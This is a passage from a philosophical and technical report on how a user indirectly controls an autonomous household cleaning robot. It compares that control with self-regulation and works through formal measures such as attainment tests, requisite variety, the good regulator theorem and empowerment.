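Forming a belief is different from managing it. Suppose somebody offers the user 100 euros to believe that the battery is fine. The offer gives the user a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the battery is fine, so the user cannot form the belief just by accepting the offer. They could still earn the money by managing the belief. They could replace the battery, so that the evidence supports the belief, or visit a hypnotist, who might produce it without any evidence.

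Hieronymi thinks answering questions is the more basic kind of control. An attitude controlled this way expresses what a person thinks, so others can ask them for their reasons. She thinks managing one's own attitude from outside is similar to managing somebody else's. Tillmann Vierkant accepts the contrast but gives managerial control more importance. He thinks the ability to treat one's own mind as something to work on is a distinctive part of human agency and helps to explain willpower. For example, Ulysses knows that he will answer the question of where to sail differently once he hears the Sirens, so he has himself tied to the mast. The ropes keep him to his earlier answer even when he no longer accepts it.

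If self-control consists in acting on one's mind as on an object, it shouldn't matter much whether the tools are inside the head. An alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom can help a person as much as a mental trick. This makes self-control more like the household user's preparations, because both involve arranging physical things to have a particular effect later. But Ulysses uses the mast to hold himself to a decision he made by answering a question, whereas the robot's behaviour doesn't hold the robot to any earlier decision of its own.

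Andy Clark's idea of ecological control shifts attention from attitudes to skills. A controller of this kind relies on dependable patterns in the body or the surroundings to supply much of the detail of what it wants to happen, instead of working it all out itself. In walking, for example, the weight and springiness of the legs help determine how they move, so the walker doesn't have to calculate the angle of each knee. The agent delegates these details to processes it does not supervise.

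A user who shuts two doors relies on dependable patterns in much the same way. The robot reliably finds a path to the kitchen when the nearer rooms are shut, so the user doesn't have to plan one. According to Clark, a person is a changing coalition of brain processes, body and technology that share control, with no small inner self that does all the real controlling and treats everything else as a tool. If that is right, the user can't be said to lack control just because the robot is outside their body.

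However, ecological control works only as well as the patterns it relies on. Someone driving on a day off may end up outside the office because they delegated the route to habit and did not notice that the habit no longer suited their plan. They can turn round when they see the building, but the household user's equivalent mistake may go uncorrected until the evening.

### Control without attention

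A good tennis player doesn't have to watch the racket to hit the ball. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) uses examples like this to argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear robots. People hand over many of their own movements to processes they don't consciously direct, as when they walk along a pavement or type a familiar PIN. They still control these activities and, if anything, can stop paying attention because they have become better at them.

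The argument depends on a distinction between having control, which is a capacity, and controlling, which is an activity. A security guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves tunnel in from below is controlling but does not have control. A bad tennis player who concentrates hard on every arm movement is in a similar position. A practised walker, by contrast, has control without doing any controlling besides walking.

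Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio then extend this to machines. Suppose the lights in an office corridor come on automatically when someone walks through the door. The people who work there no longer flip a switch, but they may have more control over their energy use, because the system turns the lights off even when people would forget to. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio need only the weaker claim that people can hand over the activity of controlling something without having less control over it.

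This holds only if people keep overall control of the system. If the members of the department chose the automatic lights at a meeting and could reverse the choice at another, they have overall control even without an off switch. They lack it if university administrators imposed the lights and the department has no say, even if they like the result. More dangerous machines may require more control than this. A political leader who approved the use of autonomous military drones but has no button to shut them down may be responsible for them, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio deny that she still controls them.

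The household user probably has overall control in this sense, because they can stop using the robot, change its schedule or reopen the doors tomorrow. A tenant whose landlord runs the robot and sets its schedule may have much less control, even with the same doors and furniture.

One difference between tennis and office lights weakens the argument. The tennis player can stop watching the racket because the player has become more skilful. When people install automatic lights, the skill comes from the engineers, and the people in the corridor may know no more about lighting than before. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio assume that people normally hand a task to a system because it does the task better, but they admit in a note that commercial pressure may also be a reason. Practising a skill therefore gives a person some evidence that they can trust the process they delegate to, but buying a robot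 does not.

The argument does not imply that people should delegate everything. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio prefer direct conscious control when the routine guiding less conscious behaviour may conflict with the person's general goals, or when an outside agent might take over the behaviour and turn it against them. Driving to the office on a day off is a harmless example of the first risk. A stranger with access to the robot's settings would pose the second. The argument defeats the objection that nobody consciously directs the robot's wheels, but the user still has to show that these risks are small enough.

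### How far the comparison goes

Guiding a robot can be a way of regulating one's own life. Shalev and Oron-Gilad (2015), in *What do we think we are doing*, imagine Mrs Brown, who is 80 and physically frail but wants to live independently. Her robot, Rupert, helps her do so. When she walks to the shop, she can set it to lead and find the safest path. At home she may prefer it to stay on call. Shalev and Oron-Gilad call this coupled self-regulation and treat Mrs Brown and Rupert as an unequal team, in which she remains the owner but the robot is more dominant at some times than at others.

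This shows that a robot can help someone regulate themselves, but not that Mrs Brown controls Rupert in the way she controls her own mood or habits. A walking stick also helps her to live independently, but leaning on it isn't self-control. Whether the two kinds of control are alike depends on what she knows about the robot and what sort of thing she is managing.

People usually have better access to their own state than to a robot's. Bermúdez gives an important role to the feeling of mental effort, which signals that a method is becoming demanding and that another might be better. People have this feeling while they are still acting. The household user gets no comparable signal when the robot has trouble with the fringe of a rug. Shalev and Oron-Gilad recommend that robots report their own state and the progress of the task, but the user then depends on whoever decided what the robot should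 report.

The advantage is smaller than it first appears. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio point out that people can be ignorant of their own psychology, as when they make a Freudian slip. They also cite experiments in which exposure to certain words influenced people's behaviour without their noticing, though they acknowledge doubts about whether the results can be replicated. A robot's faults may even be easier to predict than a body's, because somebody designed the robot. A user with a manual and a map of the last run might understand the robot's route better than their own bad temper.

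The interests involved also differ. When Tom struggles with the wine, the wish to save for a house and the wish to drink are both his, and he would enjoy either result. Temptation can also lead a person to rationalize, for example by telling himself that a half-price bottle is really a saving. A cleaning robot is easier to manage than a person's appetite because it has no competing wish to clean the study and doesn't invent reasons to go in.

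Nothing guarantees that the robot's behaviour will serve the user. A person's appetites and plans are at least both their own, and many of those appetites are useful to them. The robot's policy comes from a manufacturer, who may want to sell replacement brushes or collect maps of people's homes. The user's interests may therefore conflict with the manufacturer's, even though the robot itself wants nothing.

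Indirect control depends on experience, which can become outdated faster with a robot than with oneself. Tom learns from one shopping trip how to prepare for the next. He remembers the struggle, makes the plan and faces the wine again himself, and his habits rarely change overnight. The household user also learns from experience, but a software update or a replacement robot could suddenly make months of it useless. An if-then plan also has a lasting effect on the person who makes it. Closing a door does not change a robot that does not learn, so the user has to close the door again before the next run.

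Continuity between a person's earlier and later selves also creates a problem. When Ulysses begs his crew to untie him, one can ask why his earlier decision should overrule his present one, since both are his. People who bind themselves in advance sometimes learn something that gives them a good reason to change their minds, and the binding stops them from acting on it. This problem doesn't arise when a robot bumps into a closed door, because the robot has made no competing decision for the user to overrule.

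Guiding a robot differs from regulating oneself in who performs the resulting action. If Tom avoids the wine aisle and comes home without a bottle, he has done the shopping and kept to his plan. When an if-then plan makes someone buy a salad almost automatically, that person still buys the salad. When a robot cleans the kitchen, the user does not clean it in this sense, so the comparison with habits fails here.

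The comparison with moods still holds, because a mood is not an action. When Emma puts on a record and her sadness lifts, only the first is something she does. The second happens in her as a result. Likewise, the household user shuts the doors, and the cleaning happens as a result. In both cases, the person's action ends before the process they wanted to influence has finished. The remaining difference is that the process the user influences takes place in a machine rather than in the user.

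The deepest difference is that people can reconsider many of their own beliefs and intentions in light of reasons, as well as manage them. If Tim asks Tom why he intends to buy the wine, Tom can look at his reasons, find them poor and give up the intention. A cleaning robot turns left at a table leg because of its policy and its sensors. It has not settled whether turning left is a good idea, so nobody can change its course by showing that it is a bad one, and the user has only managerial control over it.

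Moods are again the closer match. Emma may feel a little sad for no reason, and hearing that there is nothing to be sad about may not help, so she turns to music. A user who can't reason with a robot is no worse off than Emma is with her mood, and being unable to reason with something doesn't rule out controlling it.

Some robots might respond to reasons in a limited way. In one of Shalev and Oron-Gilad's examples, Mrs Brown and a robot called Rupert are carrying a reclining chair to the porch when the phone rings. She says she needs to answer it, and Rupert has to understand that the goal has changed and pause without being ordered to stop. In another, Rupert can't reach a pillow in the top cupboard, so it warns her against climbing up and asks whether there is another pillow on a lower shelf. Unlike a bumper, which responds only to contact, Rupert responds to what Mrs Brown is trying to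 do.

It is less clear whether this counts as answering to reasons. A program could pause in response to a ringing phone and certain words without anything like a judgement that answering the phone is more important than moving the chair. On Hieronymi's account, answering to reasons depends on whether the robot has settled a question for itself, which useful behaviour alone does not show. If a robot did settle such questions, the user could influence it by offering reasons, as people influence one another. Steering it by shutting doors would then start to seem like a way to avoid reasoning with it.

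Moods and prepared situations are therefore the examples of self-regulation that best support the claim that users control their robots. They show that a person can control something without commanding it, reasoning with it or correcting it from moment to moment. Habits and decisions support the claim less, because people perform their habits and make their decisions themselves.

### Self-control or control over a person?

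The comparison is also relevant to whether control over a robot is good. Most discussions of machines treat control as valuable because losing it is dangerous, but people also value some kinds of control for their own sake. The Stoics thought of self-control as part of virtue. Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth, but only when combined with a good will, since composure makes a villain more dangerous. Spectators admire a gymnast's control over her body even though it serves no further purpose.

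Controlling other people, by contrast, is often considered wrong. Slavery is the extreme case, but an employer who dictates how staff spend their evenings also does something wrong. Being under someone else's control seems bad in itself, even if the controller is kind.

Given these two attitudes, control over a robot may be good in itself as well as useful if it is a form of self-control. If it is or resembles control over a person, it may be troubling even when it keeps everyone safe.

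The hopeful half of the argument depends on a machine being able to form part of a person's own agency. Its defenders suggest that a machine's goals may be the goals of the people who use it, so that they act through the machine. Someone who loses control of it would then resemble a person who drinks too much and loses control of a car. Organisations could also show a kind of collective self-control, as when a hospital controls its diagnostic software, or a lack of it, as when a military unit fails to control its weapons.

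For the household robot, this seems to stretch the idea of self-control. The user does not do the cleaning, cannot feel what the robot is doing and cannot reconsider its movements as they might reconsider an intention. Preparing the flat well may show the user's foresight and patience, but a gardener who protects young plants from frost may show the same qualities without the plants becoming part of the gardener. The claim is more plausible for a robotic arm that follows its wearer's intentions closely.

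The troubling half of the argument applies even if robots are not persons. Some philosophers think robots could become persons because of their abilities or because of how people relate to them, and others doubt it. But even a robot without a mind can represent a human being if it looks and behaves like one. A person who enjoys hitting such a robot may be glorifying violence against people. Wanting complete power over a lifelike robot might likewise express an objectionable view of how one person may treat another.

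This creates a dilemma, because a humanoid robot that nobody controls could be dangerous. One way out is to give robots a human form only when there is a strong reason, such as therapy for children with autism. Another is to control the robot in a way that makes clear how wrong it would be to treat a person like this. Who the robot resembles may matter too. It doesn't seem very disturbing for someone to make a robotic copy of themselves and control it completely, but most people would object if a stranger made and controlled a copy of them.

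One reply to the argument is that complete control is the wrong concern, because hardly anyone wants it. A person who determined everything a robot did, including when and exactly how, would lose most of the benefit of having an autonomous robot. Even a jealous person, who may want to decide what their partner wears and whom they meet, doesn't usually want to control how often their partner blinks or how much cereal they eat. Rightly or wrongly, people want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation.

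Replacing complete control with considerable control makes the argument more realistic, since the household user wants a clean kitchen and does not want to choose the robot's every turn. But it does not remove the moral problem, because the jealous partner's considerable control is already bad.

The reply therefore includes the further claim that considerable control over another person is not always wrong. Parents stop their children from running into the road, and the head of a research project makes sure the team does the work it has promised. These roles permit control and sometimes require it, but only within limits. An employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with their religion. The owner of a humanoid robot for emotional support may make sure it is safe and actually helps, but forcing it to say slurs or destroy itself would go beyond the robot's purpose. On this view,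 the person who controls a humanoid robot may resemble a reasonable employer more than an abusive partner.

The examples show that control over people can be acceptable, but some of the reasons it is acceptable do not apply to robots. An employee has agreed to the job and can resign. A parent's control serves the child's interests and decreases as the child grows up. A robot without interests neither benefits from control nor consents to it. If it also cannot be wronged, the owner does not need its permission, and the only remaining question is what the owner's conduct represents.

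The answer depends on how the owner exercises control as well as on how much they have. In Hieronymi's contrast, people who ask a colleague to work in another room and explain why let the colleague decide whether the reasons are good, whereas people who lock the other doors so that the colleague ends up there manage the colleague like an object. Shutting doors to steer a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have this meaning, because the vacuum has no judgment of its own to bypass and nothing about it suggests a person. If the robot looks human and talks, watching a user arrange the home to steer it might be more disturbing than watching them give it a plain command.

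## What must a model of indirect control contain?

The household user can't reason with the robot, so they have to know how it will respond to changes around it. A model of indirect control must describe that response. It must also describe what the user wants, what they can change and what they can find out, because two people with the same robot and the same flat may differ in how well they can steer it.

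### The robot, the flat and the user

The robot's behaviour follows from its policy:

a = π(o)

Here o is what the robot senses, π is the policy and a is the action it selects. If o is a pressed bumper, a might be backing off and turning. A second equation describes how the situation changes:

s′ = f(s, a, u, w)

The present state, s, covers the robot and the flat, including the dirt on each floor, the battery charge and which doors are open. The next state, s′, depends on s, on the robot's action, on the user's intervention, u, and on disturbances, w. Disturbances are everything else that affects the result, such as a flatmate dropping a bag in the hall.

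Suppose the user shuts the study door before work, which changes s. Hours later the robot's bumper touches the door, so o differs from what it would have been with the door open. The policy then selects a different action, and the robot continues down the hall. The user's intervention does not appear in the first equation because it affects the robot's action only through the flat and the robot's sensors. With a joystick, the first equation would be a = u, and there would be no policy. Changing a general setting, such as how thoroughly the robot cleans each patch, would instead replace π with a slightly different policy.

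A robot with a memory may respond differently to the same sensor reading on different days. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz allow for this by making the robot's action depend on its computational state as well as its sensors, and by including its memory, maps and stored data in the overall state. The equations above also allow for this if s includes the robot's memory and o includes whatever the robot retrieves from it.

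The user does not need to follow every step the robot takes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a model in which a human and a robot act at the same time and the robot cannot observe the human's goal. For each action the human might take, the model averages over the robot's possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to select each one. Suppose that when the user shuts the study door, the robot turns left at the end of the hall on 70% of runs and right on the other 30%. It reaches the kitchen on 90% of the runs where it turns left and on half of those where it turns right. The user can plan with the combined figure, 78%, and treat the robot as part of the surroundings without knowing anything about the turns.

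On the user's side, the model must contain a goal, a set of interventions, and the user's at least rough idea of how the robot will respond to each intervention. A goal is a set of acceptable states and a deadline. For example, many states satisfy "a clean kitchen floor at six", and they differ in where the robot is parked and how it got there.

Finally, the user needs to observe something relevant and have enough time to act on it. If they get home at half past five, see a dirty floor, and a run takes an hour, the robot can't finish before guests arrive at six. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish correcting an error from responding to its cause. A cow's brain raises heat production only after its blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its temperature rises without falling first.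 Correcting errors always leaves some variation in the result, which responding to causes can in principle remove.

Inspecting the kitchen in the evening reveals a problem only after it has affected the cleaning. Checking the robot's battery in the morning can reveal the cause beforehand, much as the body senses cold air before the blood cools. The morning check suits the household user better because they are out all afternoon, but it works only for causes they know about, so an unexpected bag will still leave a dirty strip.

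### Two tests of control

Shepherd's success rates and Dennett's requirement that a controller could have produced other results suggest two tests of control. Combining them is this report's proposal, not an established definition, and someone might reasonably choose different thresholds.

The attainment test requires a stated range of conditions, C, and probability, p. A user passes the test for a goal if, in every condition in C, they would reach the goal with probability at least p if they pursued it. This is stricter than requiring an average success rate of p. If C includes days with a full battery and days with a worn one, and p is 0.8, a user who succeeds on 95% of the former and 5% of the latter fails the test, even if worn batteries are rare.

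A user passes the different-goal test if, with a different goal, they would have intervened differently and got a different outcome. The test leaves out any flatmate who stands ready to step in.

Attainment alone is not enough because the robot may succeed without any help. Goodrich and colleagues define a robot's "fulfilment" as the share of its possible courses of behaviour that reach the goal in time. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner has a fulfilment of one if it only has to keep a room at or below some temperature. A robot that always cleans the hall also has a fulfilment of one for that task, so its user would pass the attainment test for a clean hall without doing anything.

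Fulfilment can change sharply with the conditions. Goodrich and colleagues computed policies for a simulated robot crossing a grid from one corner to the other. When the robot moved in the intended direction only 40% of the time, the best policy steered it back towards a spot near the start, because the way out led through narrow passages where it risked hitting walls. Fulfilment was high when the robot moved more reliably, gave more weight to distant rewards and had more time. Someone who had watched it only under these better conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave under the others, even though the walls and the goal were the same.

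Passing the different-goal test alone is not enough either. Suppose a faulty app swaps the labels of two rooms, so a user who asks for the kitchen gets the study, and vice versa. Different goals lead to different outcomes, but the outcome is always the wrong one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse such scrambled interfaces using goal revelation, their term for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their example with two goals, a working interface achieved each goal with probability 0.9 and a scrambled one never did, but both revealed 0.9 bits about the goal, where one bit would be enough to identify it.

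In the household version, a user who discovered that the app swaps the kitchen and the study could ask for the study whenever they wanted the kitchen. They would then pass both tests, even though the app had not been fixed. Control therefore depends on what the user knows as well as on how the device works.

The most practical way to combine the tests is to check attainment for several incompatible goals. If a user usually gets the kitchen cleaned first when they want that, and the study when they want that, they must be producing different outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this, and they also show how to use ordinary records. One compares how often the person's goal comes about with how often it would come about by chance:

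revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Here P is the rate at which people achieve their goals, and q is the chance that an outcome satisfies a goal picked at random. Suppose the robot cleans one of four rooms each day, the user wants each room equally often, and the robot cleans the room they want on 80% of days. Then P is 0.8 and q is 0.25, so the outcomes carry at least 0.96 of a possible 2 bits of information about what the user wanted. If the robot cleans all four rooms every day, the user always gets what they want, but q is also 1, so the formula gives zero and the outcomes provide no evidence of control.

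The different-goal test must use goals that call for different results. Wanting a clean kitchen for guests leads to the same preparations as wanting one for the landlord, and that would not count as a failure of control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable patterns of behaviour, the outcome can reveal at most one bit about the goals.

Even with an agreed set of goals, it may be unclear which of two users has more control. One user might be able to get any of four rooms cleaned with probability 0.5, while another can always get the kitchen cleaned but has no influence over the other rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham that raises each probability to a power ζ, adds the results and takes the logarithm. The first user scores higher with ζ at 1.5, the two tie at 2, and the second scores higher at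 3. The choice of ζ expresses how much one values reliability over breadth, and facts about the robot do not determine it.

### Finding out what an intervention does

Suppose the user sometimes lays a marker across the corridor to the bedrooms. In their records, the robot reaches the kitchen on 80% of runs with the marker and 30% without it. The marker may cause this difference, but perhaps the user only remembers the marker on organised mornings, when they also charge the robot, and the charging causes it.

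The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation explains what is missing. For Woodward, X causes Y if Y would change under a suitable intervention on X. A suitable intervention must take over from whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with other causes of Y. Laying the marker only on organised mornings doesn't qualify, because the robot also has a full battery on those mornings. Lifting the chairs every time the marker goes down doesn't qualify either, because the cleared floor may itself help the robot. The user could meet Woodward's conditions by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to lay the marker and changing nothing else.

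Once users know what works, they no longer need to test each step separately. A user who wants a clean kitchen can lay the marker, lift the chairs and charge the battery all at once, and all of this is "intervention" in the ordinary sense. Woodward's stricter sense matters for learning what each step contributes, which becomes important when one of the steps is no longer possible.

On Woodward's account, a causal relationship can be genuine even if it holds only within limits. The marker might work on tiles but not on a patterned carpet that confuses the robot's sensor. The range of conditions in the attainment test has to reflect such limits. From here on, we assume that the coin tosses confirmed the figures of 80% and 30%.

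### What the user can reach and what they can see

Control engineers call a system controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. They call it observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs over a finite period. Neither property follows from the other.

A small example shows how controllability can fail. Let k be the dirt in the kitchen and m the dirt in the study, and suppose the user can change only the thoroughness setting, u, which removes the same amount from both:

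k′ = k − u
m′ = m − u

The user can't change the difference k − m. They can make both rooms cleaner, but they can't clean the kitchen without also cleaning the study. The state has two dimensions, and the user can move it along only one of them. This restriction goes away if the user can close the study door.

Observability can fail in the same flat. A user who checks only how full the robot's dustbin is learns only how much dirt it has collected in total. A half-full bin could mean a clean kitchen, a clean study or two half-cleaned rooms.

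The household user does not need full controllability. They only need to be able to reach the outcomes they might want, which engineers treat as a separate and often weaker requirement. Controllability also guarantees less than the attainment test does. It means that some sequence of interventions would work, but the user may not know which one, and a disturbance could make it fail.

### Having enough different responses

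A user may also have too few interventions for the variety of things that can go wrong. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the underlying principle the law of requisite variety. If two disturbances need different remedies and the regulator responds to both in the same way, at least one of them will affect the result. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the relation as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

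V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of available responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcome. K is the part of V(D) that passive buffering absorbs without any response. If V measures variety in bits, each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

Suppose eight different problems can keep the robot out of the kitchen, each with its own remedy. That is 3 bits of disturbance. A bigger battery makes half of the differences irrelevant, so K is 1 bit. A user who can choose between only two preparations has 1 bit of response. This leaves at least 1 bit in the outcome, so the user can't guarantee a single result, though they might with four suitable preparations.

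The user needs the right responses as well as the right number of them, and has to know when to use each. Ashby's 1958 paper, *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, connects the law of requisite variety to a theorem by Claude Shannon about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The channel has to carry enough information about the errors. Similarly, a user who can't tell eight problems apart gains little from having eight remedies.

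Steering an autonomous robot with a few doors is consistent with the law, even though the robot can meet hundreds of small obstacles on its way, because the robot deals with most of them itself. Its policy already contains responses to obstacles such as chair legs, so the user needs responses only to the problems that are left. Some interventions also work against many disturbances at once. A closed study door, for example, keeps the robot out whether it arrives from the left or the right, fast or slowly. The more a robot does for itself, the less variety its user has to supply, unless the robot's own behaviour becomes one of the disturbances by varying in ways that require a different preparation each time.

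### Does the user need a model of the robot?

Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves a much weaker theorem than its title suggests. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", anyone who controlled a robot well would need to have a model of it.

The proof concerns a system S and a regulator R, which together determine an outcome Z. The best regulator is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. In technical terms, it minimises the entropy of Z:

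H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and increases as the probabilities spread out.

*a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* considers a case with three equally likely system states. In two of them, the regulator's action leads to outcome 1. In the third, the regulator chooses with equal probability between an action that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. The regulator can reduce this to zero by always taking the first action in the third state. In general, a regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common.

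The regulator might still choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby dismiss this as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the regulator takes exactly one action for each state of the system, so R = h(S) for some function h. This completes the proof, and the regulator is a "model" only in the sense that its action is a function of the system's state.

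Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, because they are needlessly complex, so "every" in the title is too strong. The function h can also be trivial. If the same action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it satisfies the theorem. A user who lays the marker every morning out of habit, without thinking about batteries or bedrooms, could satisfy the theorem this way.

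Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, because a predictable outcome can be the wrong one. A thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit is very predictable, and so is a robot that never reaches the kitchen when its user wants it there. A model of indirect control therefore has to include the user's goal separately from entropy.

The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which the household user does not. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth drops this assumption. His regulator sees only some data and maximises expected utility, so its best action depends on the probability of each state given the data. *a generalization of the good regulator theorem* takes the same approach and includes unobserved factors that also affect the system. For the household user, this means preparing for a weak battery when they know only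 that it is probably weak.

Other critics object to the theorem's definition of a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that it covers systems that plainly use no internal model. He thinks a real internal model makes predictions that represent features of the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish the main claim.

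*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a replacement that covers every good regulator. It defines an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable states that the agent and its environment together never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set allows for that internal state. These beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive.

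Because the theorem is so general, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so on this reading it always believes the same thing. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, since another observer could interpret the same system differently. Their theorem therefore can't show that the household user has to picture how the robot works, because it applies equally well to a doorstop.

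Wentworth identifies conditions under which a regulator must keep a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, information must arrive in more than one stage, and storage must be limited enough that the regulator keeps as little information as it can. The later information must also be able to change the task in so many ways that any difference in the probabilities the regulator assigns to the system's possible states could matter to some task. The least it can then store is equivalent to the full set of those probabilities.

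No real user meets these conditions exactly, but they suggest when a habit stops being enough. A user who wants the kitchen clean every day only needs to lay the marker. Another user might check the robot at breakfast, learn at noon whether the guests are coming, and then decide to have the study cleaned instead. That user needs to remember facts about the battery and the robot's route that could matter whichever room they choose, and could also pass the different-goal test. The theorem does not prove that control requires a model, but without one, someone who wants to choose between outcomes in changing conditions must rely mostly on trial and error.

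### How much influence is available?

Empowerment measures how much a person or machine could affect what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013) presents it as a combination of controllability and observability, because it depends on how much an agent can change and how much of the change the agent can perceive. Formally, it is a channel capacity, the most information that someone's choice of action could convey about the later state:

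E = max I(U; S′)

I(U; S′) is the mutual information between the user's intervention and the next state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing interventions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes this maximum as the greatest potential causal flow from an agent's actions to what it later senses. It measures what the agent could do, regardless of what the agent does.

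Empowerment is zero if an agent's actions change nothing. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that it is log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states. A user who could send the robot to any of four rooms would therefore have 2 bits. Extra actions with the same effect do not increase empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Its empowerment is one bit because it has two effects to choose from.

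The marker gives the user much less than one bit of control. If the robot reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8 when the marker is down and 0.3 when it isn't, and only the visit to the kitchen counts as an outcome, the user's empowerment for a single run is about 0.19 bits. It is this low despite the 80% success rate because the robot often goes to the kitchen without the marker and sometimes doesn't go when the marker is down.

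People can misjudge what they are able to do, so *Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment in two ways. Objective empowerment uses the true effects of an agent's actions, and subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent believes its actions have. A user who wrongly thinks the robot ignores markers has less subjective than objective empowerment, and will probably not use them.

Empowerment doesn't measure whether the available influence is useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two robot policies in a simple simulated world with four possible goals. Under the first, the human can flip any of seven switches that have no bearing on any goal, but the robot blocks progress towards the goals. Under the second, the switches are frozen, but the human can achieve whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the human has 9 bits of empowerment under the first policy and about 3.7 under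 the second, so a system designed to maximise its user's empowerment would choose the first. A household robot would have the same problem if its owner could choose among hundreds of melodies and light colours but couldn't keep it out of the study.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. If the user's empowerment is zero, changing their goal could not change the pattern of outcomes, so the user fails the different-goal test. But high empowerment does not show that the user would pass either test.

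The two measures can disagree even when every kind of influence is useful. In 50,000 randomly generated situations with eight actions and five outcomes, all of them possible goals, average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average revelation 0.497. Within groups of 50 situations, the one with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation only 57.8% of the time. Someone comparing robots by the influence they offer should therefore also check what users can achieve with each one.

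### Three tries and a hidden mode

A user who can try more than once may do much better than 80%. Suppose they schedule three runs and need only one to reach the kitchen. If the runs are independent, all three fail with the marker in place with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the user succeeds with probability 0.992. Without the marker, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the user succeeds with probability 0.657.

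Now suppose the 80% is an average over two kinds of afternoon. On one afternoon in ten, dirty charging contacts put the robot in a low-power mode, so it stays near its charging station and never reaches the kitchen, whatever the user has laid on the floor. On the other afternoons, the marker works with probability 8/9 on each run. A single run still succeeds 80% of the time, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. But the probability that at least one of three runs on the same afternoon succeeds is now 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)³), or about 0.90.

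| Runs in one afternoon | Marker, independent runs | No marker, independent runs | Marker, with the low-power mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.510 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.899 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.900 |

More runs can't raise the figure above 0.9, because they help only against bad luck that varies from run to run, and the low-power mode lasts through all of them.

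The table also shows a less obvious drawback of repetition, which is that the user contributes less to the result as the attainment test becomes easier to pass. With independent runs, the marker adds 0.5 to the chance of success on a single run but less than 0.03 over ten runs, because by then the robot would almost certainly have reached the kitchen without the marker.

A record of single runs on separate afternoons would not reveal the low-power mode, since the overall success rate is 80% whether or not the mode exists. Repeated runs on the same afternoon would reveal it, because two runs both fail about 11% of the time with the mode, compared with 4% if the runs are independent. A user who knows that the mode exists can also learn from failures as they happen. After one failed run, the probability that the robot is in low-power mode rises from 10% to 50%. After two, it is 90%, and the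 chance that a third run will work has fallen to about 9%.

If wiping the contacts ends the mode, wiping them helps the user more than scheduling that third run. If they wipe the contacts before the first run, the probability of success within three runs is 0.999. It is about 0.998 if they wait until one run has failed, and about 0.988 if they wait until two have failed. The number of runs is the same in each case, so the improvement comes from knowing about a part of the robot's state that the marker doesn't affect and having an intervention that can change it.

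Knowledge without such an intervention would not get the robot into the kitchen. If the stated range of conditions includes the low-power mode, a user who can't end that mode fails the attainment test at any required probability above zero, however high their average success rate. After two failed runs, they would at least know to mop the floor themselves.

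## How do engineers steer machines without commanding each action?

The household user wipes the charging contacts, which changes something inside the robot, and leaves the robot to find its own way to the kitchen. In many engineering methods, a person similarly changes a state, a setting or the surroundings, and the robot's policy determines how it responds. The methods differ in how much they leave to the robot and how much the person must know about the robot.

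### Changing a robot's internal states

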